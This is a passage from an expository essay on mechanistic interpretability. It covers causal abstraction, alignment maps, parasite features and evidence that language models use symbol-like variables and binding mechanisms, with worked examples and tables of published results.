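The translation takes an output of zero to mean that C is 1, and a positive output to mean that C is 0. It takes B₁ to be 1 when the first two hidden units are equal, and does the same for B₂ with the other two. If all inputs are 0 or 1, there are four cases:

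| First pair | Second pair | *a* | *b* | Sum before ReLU | Output | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| equal | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |

An interchange intervention on the first two hidden units can only switch *a* between 0 and 1 or leave it unchanged. The network then always behaves as it does in the row of the table that the circuit predicts. For inputs of 0 and 1, the symbolic explanation is exactly right about the outputs and the effect of every interchange.

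With other numbers as inputs, the explanation is still right whenever at least one pair matches. If neither pair matches, the circuit outputs 1, but the network does so only if |*a* − *b*| is no more than 0.99(*a* + *b*). When *a* is the larger difference, this simplifies to *a* ≤ 199*b*. So the explanation fails when both differences are non-zero and one is more than 199 times the other. For example, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.004, the sum is 0.996 − 0.99396 = 0.00204, and the network's output is the same as if the second pair matched.

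The explanation also depends on the hidden units staying within their normal range. No input turns on both of the first two units, but an experimenter could force both to 1. The first pair would then count as equal under the translation, but the next layer would respond as if *a* were 2.

For this network, we can say exactly which inputs the symbolic account holds for. Someone who tested only inputs of 0 and 1 would find perfect agreement and have no reason to suspect that the account fails on others. Anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm should therefore say which inputs the claim covers.

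### Variables spread over several units

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can hide an algorithm. Their example is a network that should turn on when both of its inputs are on. It has two hidden units,

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

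and its output is *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8, where a positive number means "on". The obvious algorithm copies each input into a variable of its own and then checks that both variables are on. Suppose the base input is (off, on) and the source input is (on, on). Replacing the first variable with its value from the source should turn the output on.

| | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (off, on) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20, off |
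| Source input (on, on) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08, on |
| Base input with *h*₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26, off |
| Base input with the rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08, on |

Swapping the first hidden unit doesn't give the output the algorithm predicts, because that unit holds a mixture of both inputs. But the hidden layer only rotates the input vector by 20 degrees. If the experimenter reverses the rotation, the first coordinate is exactly the first input. Swapping that coordinate and then reapplying the rotation gives the predicted output.

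Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher proposes an algorithm, picks a layer of the network and decides how many coordinates to give each variable. The search starts from an arbitrary rotation and repeats the following steps for many pairs of inputs:

1. Rotate the layer's activation vectors for the base and the source.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's.
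3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error.

The network's own weights never change. After the search, the researcher measures interchange accuracy on input pairs not used in the search. A later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to use for each variable.

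Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on the equality puzzle and used the search to find a rotation under which the three-gate circuit had an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent. They could not find separate groups of units that worked as well. The result is notable because some critics of neural networks had expected this puzzle to require a symbolic architecture, yet the network learned a symbolic algorithm without being built to use one.

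In a second experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another when they differed by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". A variable for "the first word implies the second" also scored 100 per cent, but the coordinates assigned to it held the identities of the two words separately. The interchange test could not detect this, because moving both words together has the same effect as moving the relation between them. The variables in the equality network did not split into separate input identities, which is much better evidence that the network had computed the relation by that layer.

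### Why an unrestricted map proves too much

The definition of causal abstraction allows any alignment map that loses no information, not only rotations, and some of these maps give odd results. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes B₁ and then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without computing B₂. B₂ can still be recovered by checking whether B₁ agrees with the final answer. Under that map, the second circuit implements the first. But to set B₁ to 0, an experimenter would have to change two mechanisms at once, fixing B₁ and rewriting the next gate so that it outputs whether the last two inputs differ.

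Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the maps, this problem affects nearly everything. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs always produce different activation vectors in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
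4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right output for every input.

If these conditions hold, every algorithm that solves the task counts as an abstraction of the network under some alignment map, when tested only by interchange interventions.

In the trained lamp network, for example, the hidden unit detects "neither on", so an explanation in terms of a unit that detects "both on" is wrong about what would happen if someone changed that unit. An unrestricted map can still make this explanation pass. Suppose the four switch settings are numbered 1 to 4, with 4 for "both on". The output unit receives three numbers, one from each switch and one from the hidden unit, and the map can translate them into (1, 1, 1) for setting 1, (2, 2, 2) for setting 2,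 and so on. The first coordinate can then stand for "both on", which counts as true when that coordinate is 4.

If setting 2, with one switch on, is the base and setting 4 is the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (4, 2, 2), which no setting produces. The map can therefore translate (4, 2, 2) back into any unused state of the network. According to the algorithm, a "both on" signal should turn the lamp off, so the map sends it to a state in which the lamp is off. The map can treat all twelve such mixtures in the same way, which gives the false explanation an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent.

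The general proof follows the same plan, one layer at a time. If the inputs can be listed, so can all the states that inputs and interchanges produce. A coordinate can take more values than any list can hold, so the map can give each state its own value in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole state, which is enough to look up any of the algorithm's variables. An interchange creates a new combination of coordinates that identifies both the base and the source, and these determine what the algorithm would do. The map sends this combination to an unused activation vector that makes the network do the same. The third assumption guarantees that there are always enough such vectors, because a vector that clearly produces an output still produces it after a small change.

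In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm and the network displays the answer, much as the program found in a wall comes entirely from Putnam's labels. But the theorem is stronger than Putnam's argument because it covers interventions, which were supposed to rule out such cases.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost always meet the second assumption, if their activations are exact numbers rather than the rounded ones computers store. The third can fail for some words in a large vocabulary. The fifth excludes networks that get the task wrong, so the theorem is narrower than the slogan that any network implements any algorithm.

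### Maps fitted to untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained different kinds of maps on real networks. The simplest assigned whole units to variables, the next rotated the activations as in the original alignment search, and the most flexible were reversible neural networks.

In a network trained on the equality puzzle, rotations found the two equality variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Flexible maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, so a researcher's conclusion about where the variables were easy to find would have depended on the type of map used. Flexible maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network that still had its initial random weights.

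The results for language models are more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from many points in training. In each text, two people were mentioned, such as Juana and Kristi, and then one of them, say Kristi, gave something to the other. The model had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was mentioned first or second, and it outputs the other name. Flexible maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent on models of every size even when the weights were random and the models had learned no English. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest models after training, which never learned the task.

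These models break the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiments show that the problem also occurs where the theorem doesn't apply. A test that an untrained model passes perfectly provides no evidence about what a trained model has learned.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model, with 410 million parameters, through training. It began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout, including before training started. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a rotation came close to perfect only for the fully trained model. So the algorithm's variable became much easier to extract as the model learned the task, as one would expect if the model had come to use it.

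### Allowing only linear maps

Many researchers already allow only rotations or other linear maps, which find information in a form that the next layer can easily use. Rotations also tracked the performance of the 410-million-parameter model more closely than flexible maps did. However, a linear map will miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store variables this way when memorising sequences, but said in 2025 that they knew of no such case in a large language model trained on ordinary text.

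A linear map can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens, using an imaginary model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. The model has one unit that records the subject's gender but affects nothing, and a direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

Here is a version with numbers. The gender unit is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". The verb unit is −1 in both cases, because both subjects are singular, and the verb becomes plural if this unit is positive. Apart from a change of scale, rotating the two units by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and their difference:

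| | Gender unit | Verb unit | Sum | Verb minus gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −3 | −1 | −4 | 2 |
| "The woman" | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| "The man" with the sum from "the woman" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After the swap, the verb unit is 2 and the model writes "the man are". The experiment seems to show that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the gender unit isn't connected to anything. The rotation combined a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

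The same thing happens in real models. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps that rotate the activations and then apply any invertible linear change to the first two coordinates, which makes them only slightly more flexible than rotations. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, such a map made a subject's gender appear to control the verb's number. This case is harmless because nobody would propose that as an algorithm for English.

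Their second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, most people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. If a language model does this too, replacing the value of its "carry" variable with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

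Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two directions that the map had found. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and removing two random directions left it at about 99.1 per cent. Of the 100 pairs of final digits, 45 require a carry, so a model that depended on these directions for carrying should have made far more mistakes. The geometry also suggested that the model did not use the carry variable the map had found. Inputs with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the answer changed along another at right angles to it. The two directions largely coincided for a variable that models do use, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

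Removing part of a network can also mislead, because later parts of a language model can partly compensate for a missing component, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They compare this to research on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. They conclude that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does, and that researchers should choose interventions for which rival accounts predict different results. In the carry experiment, removal is such an intervention, because a real carry variable and a parasite give the same results when swapped but different results when removed.

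### Charging for complexity

Another possible remedy is to allow any map but penalise complexity. This fits the training results, where an untrained model needed a deep map and a trained one needed only a shallow map or a rotation. But it is hard to decide how heavily to penalise complexity. Researchers had the same problem with probes, because a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers. They suggested limiting what a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or choosing the probe with the shortest description. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never resolved that debate, and there is no principled way to make the trade-off for alignment maps either.

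A partial solution is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and report both scores. The eight-layer map fails this comparison because it scores about as well before training as after. A rotation that scores poorly before training and well afterwards has detected something the network learned. But parasites can pass both this comparison and a penalty for complexity. The map that found the false carry variable added only a two-by-two grid of numbers to a rotation, so the penalty would hardly have affected it. A trained model is also more likely than an untrained one to have clear directions that a parasite can combine.

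### Judging a map by its predictions

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements an algorithm even if only a very strange map connects the two, because the map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such true claim is a good explanation. People almost always want to know what a network will do with untested inputs or after further training. An explanation that helps with this must describe the network in terms that suit how it works.

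If a child solves the equality puzzle with shapes and faces by checking whether the two items in each pair match and then comparing the results, she should also be able to solve it with arrows once she can tell up from down. If she can't, this procedure was the wrong description of what she had learned, however well it fitted her earlier answers.

There is some evidence that this standard works for networks. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names absent from the map's training data, interchange accuracy was low. The map had learned about particular names, not the roles of giver and receiver. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods for predicting whether a language model's answers will be right. One checks whether the key variables of an algorithm are present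 when the model answers, and the other uses the values of those variables. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both methods beat predictions based on features with no known causal role. For example, a model that had to say whether a price lay between two numbers might see the price in an unfamiliar currency.

Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, so their success supports combining linear maps with causal tests. It does not show that prediction alone is enough to choose between maps. Ordinary test data are also too easy. The map for the false carry variable did well on new additions because they had the same form as the ones used to find the map. A demanding test would vary something the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the names in a sentence, and check that removing the variable makes the network perform worse.

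The argument that strange maps still give an experimenter control is not very persuasive when the map has to compute the answer first. In the lamp example, an experimenter can use the twelve mixtures to make the lamp follow the "both on" algorithm, but learns nothing about the network by doing so. Calling this "implementation" is harmless as long as nobody treats it as an explanation.

### Several algorithms in one network

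Even with strict limits on the maps, more than one algorithm may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on exclusive-or, the function of the lamp with two switches. The network was small enough to search exhaustively in two ways.

First, they took two algorithms that compute exclusive-or from simpler logic gates, and looked for units that could play the role of each gate. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Then they worked in the opposite direction, deleting parts of the network and keeping every remaining piece, or circuit, that still gave the right answers. For each of the 85 circuits this produced, they labelled the units with logic gates that fitted their activations. They found an average of about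 536 consistent labellings per circuit, or over 45,000 explanations in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the typical number of matches for proposed algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700, and the number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. A somewhat more realistic network that told handwritten 0s from 1s also had many explanations, with 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

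These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for language models. Exclusive-or has only four cases, so an explanation has little to get wrong. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several functions at once, although the decline levelled off after four functions. A language model does thousands of things with the same units, which should rule out many candidate explanations. But nobody can search a language model exhaustively to check, and researchers who find one algorithm that fits have usually tried only a few.

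Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't narrow the candidates to one, because many were equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, including those of the parts the explanation leaves out. Even then, it can be unclear where in the network a variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish each variable's location.

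Whether it matters that several algorithms can fit the same network depends on the purpose. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, if two algorithms made the same predictions about every possible intervention on a network, there would be little point in asking which was the real one. But most of Méloux and colleagues' explanations match only on the tests they have passed, and they differ on what particular units do. A researcher can therefore say that the network behaves as if it ran a certain algorithm, but not that it runs only that algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi may be right that each network has a single correct explanation, but current tests don't identify it.

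### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

It may be easier to find out whether two networks use the same algorithm than to say which algorithm it is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm by making variants of each. They alter components that have no effect on how the network performs the task, so each variant should still use the same algorithm. They measure similarity by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an algorithm, each should be no more similar to its own variants than to the other network. The score, called congruity, is 1 if similarity can't be used to distinguish a network's variants from the other network, and 0 if it always can.

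Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers that they had programmed by hand, so they knew which algorithm each one ran. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and checked the result, while two looked for duplicates by counting. With 100 variants of each program, congruity was high between networks that ran the same one. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how closely related the programs were.

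They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming the person who receives something. Earlier studies had found that models in the same family use the same circuit for this task, but that the two families use different ones. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they find to a larger one, at least for that task. The method depends on linear similarity and on knowing which components are irrelevant, so it shares some of the weaknesses of linear alignment maps. A high score also doesn't show that the shared algorithm is symbolic.

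Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across networks, training runs and model sizes. An algorithm can stay the same while the components that carry it out change, and is then a better explanation than a list of components. They also advise treating the choice of what to study, whether single units, directions or circuits, as a hypothesis that the results might overturn.

In one example, mice plan a movement and then have to wait before making it. During the wait, activity in a region on each side of the brain predicts the movement. Recordings alone could not show whether each side keeps its own copy of the plan or depends on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both, it did not return before the wait was over. Each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other,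 so an explanation that assigned the plan to a single side would have been wrong, even though activity on that side predicted the movement.

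## Evidence for variables and rules inside language models

Several groups have found something close to variables and rules inside language models. It matters whether these variables are discrete and independent of content, as symbols must be, and whether each account still holds when the wording or structure of the text changes.

### Programs written into a transformer

Someone can choose a transformer's weights so that it runs a symbolic program exactly. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published RASP, a programming language whose instructions match the operations of a transformer. For each position in a text, one instruction selects the positions that meet some condition, such as holding the same word, and another collects information from them. A transformer can do both with attention. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights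 of a working transformer.

Such a program could solve a small puzzle. Two complete triples of nonsense words, "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", come before an unfinished one, "ks ixe". The complete triples have the pattern ABA, so the missing word is "ks". If they had the pattern ABB, it would be "ixe". Three steps are enough:

1. At the third word of each complete triple, find the earlier word in that triple that is the same, and record its place. This gives 1 for ABA and 2 for ABB.
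2. At the end of the text, collect the recorded number.
3. Find the word in that place in the unfinished triple, and copy it.

No step mentions a particular word, so the program works for any words at all.

In 2024, Smolensky and several co-authors built a more general system. It consists of a language for writing production systems (if-then programs like the one that solves the two-resistor problem in four steps) and a compiler that turns these programs into transformers that run them exactly. The language can express any computation, which settles a doubt Smolensky had in 1988 about the power of networks.

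These constructions prove that transformers can process symbols, but they are not evidence about how trained models work, because training could produce quite different weights that give the same answers.

### The indirect-object circuit

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head has its own weights and can move different information. In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced how the 144 heads of GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found 26 heads that seemed to follow a simple algorithm: find the names, identify which one appears twice, and copy the other. These heads alone reproduced 87 per cent of the gap between the full model's scores for the right and wrong names. This was an early and influential case of a rule that seemed to describe a trained language model's steps as well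 as its answers.

The algorithm should fail if both names appear twice, because no name is then left over. Nainani and colleagues tried such sentences in 2024 and found that the circuit still favoured the right name, using the same heads. So Wang and colleagues had found the right components, but their rule was too simple to explain what those components do. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues reported that Pythia models solve the original task with the same kinds of heads and essentially the same algorithm as GPT-2, although Sun and Toneva's congruity score later put the two families far apart.

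### Heads that handle variables

The puzzle with the triples comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which answered correctly 95 per cent of the time after seeing two complete triples. They chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on associations between them.

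Their explanation has three stages, much like the program above. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third word of a triple with the first two and mark it as an A or a B. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the text predict which variable comes next. In late layers, "retrieval heads" retrieve the word that this variable stands for in the unfinished triple.

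Yang and colleagues tested whether a head carries a variable or a word by using pairs of texts with the same answer but different patterns. In one pair, the first text has the pattern ABA and ends with "ks ixe", and the second has the pattern ABB and ends with "ixe ks", so the answer to both is "ks". They then copied the output of a single head from the second text into the first. If the head carries the word "ks", the model's answer should not change. If it carries the variable, it now indicates B instead of A, and the answer should shift towards "ixe", which is B in the first text.

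Some heads had this effect when the experimenters copied the heads' output at the third word of each complete triple, where the abstraction heads should act. Others had it at the end of the text, where the induction heads should act. To test for retrieval heads, the experimenters used a pair of texts with the same pattern but the last two words in the opposite order, so copying a head's output would change the answer only if the head carried the word itself. The three groups appeared in the predicted order of layers, and each attended mostly to the words it would need if the explanation is correct.

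The heads also passed a removal test. When the researchers removed the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to do as much damage. It is reassuring that these heads passed both swapping and removal tests, because the false "carry" variable in Llama 3.1 8B passed a swapping test but failed a removal test. However, removing a whole head also removes anything else the head does, so the test is imprecise.

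Yang and colleagues repeated the swapping tests on 12 more models. With ten complete triples to learn from, the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models were almost always right, and each had all three kinds of heads. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads, as one would expect if the ability depends on the mechanism.

The three stages also appeared in analogies between strings of letters and in verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. The heads that mattered for the triples tended to matter for the letter strings too, but for verbal analogies the correlations were lower and sometimes negative. The models seem to reuse a strategy, but not to use the same set of components for every kind of relation.

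### Whether A and B are symbols

The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads kept some information about the particular words, so they were not purely abstract. However, a decoder trained to distinguish ABA from ABB with one set of words was over 98 per cent accurate with completely different words. Part of each output therefore indicates the pattern whatever the words are. The swapping tests replaced the whole output, so they don't show that later layers use only this part.

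The variables can also be read more simply, as positions in the triple. In both patterns, A is always the first word and B is always the second, so "the next variable is A" and "copy the word in first place" make the same predictions. Yang and colleagues suggest that abstraction heads pass on a word's place within its triple. Copying by position would still be a rule that ignores content, and Newell and Simon counted memory addresses as symbols. But a place in a list is a more limited variable than a name that can stand for anything.

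Yang and colleagues think their results partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the networks seem to acquire abstract reasoning only by developing symbol processing of their own. There is good evidence that these models solve these puzzles with something like variables, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have solved them another way. The paper also leaves open whether the models implement symbolic processes precisely or only approximate them.

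### Carrying a task from one text to another

In 2024 Todd and colleagues averaged the outputs of certain attention heads in a language model over many texts that demonstrated a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They called this average a function vector. When they added it to the model's activations on an unrelated text, the model performed the task there without any examples.

The heads that produce function vectors are mostly the same as the symbolic induction heads. Yang and colleagues scored every head on both roles and found a correlation of 0.86. The correlation with ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, was only 0.11.

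Newell and Simon required a symbol system to have expressions that designate processes. A function vector is perhaps the closest thing to such an expression in a language model's activations. An experimenter can store it, copy it and insert it elsewhere, and the model then carries out the process. Todd and colleagues could also, to some extent, add two function vectors to get one for a combined task.

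A function vector differs from a symbol in that its strength matters. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel followed the three stages in three families of models as the number of examples grew. With no examples, adding a function vector at an adjusted strength raised accuracy to as much as 86 per cent, but this depended on the retrieval stage being intact. The vector can thus largely replace the induction stage, but other parts of the model still have to find the word.

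Wessel also copied activations between texts with different numbers of examples. This raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent on texts with no examples, and from 17 to 88 per cent on texts with one. The circuit was already working weakly when the model was still usually wrong, and the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. A rule in a conventional program either applies or doesn't, so this gradual strengthening is closer to Smolensky's idea of soft tendencies that become more rule-like under favourable conditions.

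### When training produces variables

Even very small models can learn abstract patterns. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) trained a two-layer model to continue such patterns. Li and Webb (2026) wanted to find out when training leads to variables rather than something else. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, they trained many networks from scratch on the puzzle with triples, using one complete triple per text.

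Transformers with the same design as GPT-2 small developed abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. Instead, they stored the two words of the unfinished triple in different parts of the activation vector at the end of the text. For one pattern but not the other, later layers gradually rotated the vector until the correct word was in the part that determines the output. A single layer can swap the lover and the beloved in a tensor product in much the same way. The three-stage account of large models therefore only partly describes these small ones, even though both solve nearly the same puzzle.

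Li and Webb measured how far each network relied on an abstract pattern. They calculated the average activations at the third word for ABA and for ABB, then subtracted one average and added the other while the network read a new text. The flip rate is the share of texts on which the answer changed to the one that fits the other pattern. It depended strongly on how varied the training data were:

| Training data | Flip rate |
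|---|---|
| 200 different texts | near 0% |
| 100,000 different texts | 100% |
| 100 words, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 words or more, 2 patterns | near 100% |
| Any word can be A or B | 98% |
| Every word is always A or always B | near 0% |

The networks trained on 200 texts had only memorised them, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The networks in the last row are more informative. They were almost always right on new texts of the same kind, because they could learn which words were As and which were Bs. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with larger vocabularies still did well. Someone who saw only the ordinary test results would have concluded that both had learned the same rule.

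Some networks with small vocabularies first learned a non-symbolic solution that worked on new texts, and their flip rates rose sharply only after much more training. A symbolic explanation could therefore be wrong for a network at one stage of training but become correct later, even though the network's scores hardly change.

The design of the network mattered much less. A plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, although it took about twice as long to train as a transformer. Li and Webb don't know how this network applies the pattern after recognising it. A high flip rate shows that a signal independent of the words controls the answer, but it doesn't show that a process copies and combines tokens. The signal is unlikely to be an artefact of the method, because Li and Webb calculated it from averages and did not search for a direction that would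 change the output.

Large language models learn from far more varied text than any of these small networks did, which is a reason to expect them to contain variables. By the same reasoning, they may rely on associations for skills that appear in only a few forms in their training data.

### Keeping track of what belongs to whom

To answer questions about "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model has to link each person to the right food, which is called variable binding. In 2024 Feng and Steinhardt proposed that language models do this with binding IDs, which are vectors that work like numbered tags. The model adds one tag to both "Pete" and "jam" and another to both "Ann" and "pie". To retrieve what Ann loves, it finds the food with the same tag as "Ann". Binding IDs are close to symbols because the same tag can be used with any person and any food.

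Other researchers had concluded that models find the answer by its position in the text. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that this is only one of three mechanisms that operate together. In one of their examples, the original text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, in that order, and asks what Tim loves. A second text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The experimenters copied the activation vector at the end of the second text into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. The new answer depends on what the vector holds:

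| Mechanism | What the vector holds | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "the pair with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem that arises because attention in these models only draws on earlier words. When a model reads "Tim loves tea", it cannot add information about tea to the vector at "Tim". If the question is who loves tea, the model needs a pointer to "Tim" that it has created in some other way. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the food in the second text to cod, which does not appear in the original. Copying the vector no longer produced the second text's answer, because the pointer had nothing to point to. One layer later, after the model had looked up the word, copying the vector did make it answer "cod". One would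 expect a symbolic machine to separate an address from its contents in this way.

In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer for groups near the start or end, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers for groups in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups. The other two mechanisms were more precise and made up for position's weakness in the middle. The pattern held in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

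Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote an equation that adds up the three influences, and compared its predictions with a small Gemma model's probabilities after such swaps. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the full equation scored 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the answers as equally likely. The full equation treats position as a blurred signal that also favours neighbouring groups. When they made the position signal point to exactly one group, the score fell to 0.85.

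This roughly measures what a strictly discrete account leaves out. The other two signals are discrete but tied to particular words, and the positional signal, which is independent of content, is blurred rather than discrete. The blur may come partly from averaging. The results are averages over 150 swaps for each combination of positions, so a pointer that picked out exactly one position every time, but sometimes a neighbouring one, would also look blurred.

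The balance changed with the structure of the text. When the experimenters put filler sentences between the groups, the equation worked well as long as there was little filler. As they added more, the lexical mechanism weakened, and position became more important but less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained about the first half of the list, except for the first group.

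Two studies also found more than one mechanism. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found separate signals for order and word identity in the comparisons that attention makes, and changing both moved attention further than changing only one. According to *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied on position in a binding task, while models also trained on images matched items by content. So a single symbolic account may not fit every model, even for the same task.

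### Updating what belongs to whom

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found that when an instruction swaps the contents of two boxes, four Gemma and Llama models seem to leave the original pairs as they are and apply the swap only when a question comes. A programmer would probably store a table of boxes and change it right after the instruction. Suppose Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction swaps the contents of R and S. If someone then asks about Box R, the model redirects R's tag to that of Box S and retrieves the sock from where the text first mentions it.

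In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object 89 per cent of the time. The whole model was always right, and random sets of 38 heads were right 34 per cent of the time. One group of heads behaved like pointers. When the researchers replaced these heads' attention patterns with those from a text that required a different box, the model's output shifted strongly towards the object in that box.

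Attention works by comparing a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each earlier position. If the model matches tags, then changing the tag in the query should send attention to the other box. So should changing the tags in the keys. If the researchers change both, the changes should cancel out. The table gives the resulting shift in attention, where 0 means no shift:

| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
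|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

The prediction holds clearly in Gemma 2 9B and weakly in Gemma 3 12B, but the changes don't cancel out in the Llama models, which rely mostly on the keys. "Follow the tag" therefore summarizes all four models reasonably well, but it describes the mechanism well in only one or two. Even in Gemma 2 9B, changing the query switched the tag that received most attention in only 47 per cent of trials, whereas a program that compared discrete tags would switch every time. Oh and Demberg point out that their method assumes each tag is a direction in activation space, so it could underestimate the mechanism if that assumption is wrong.

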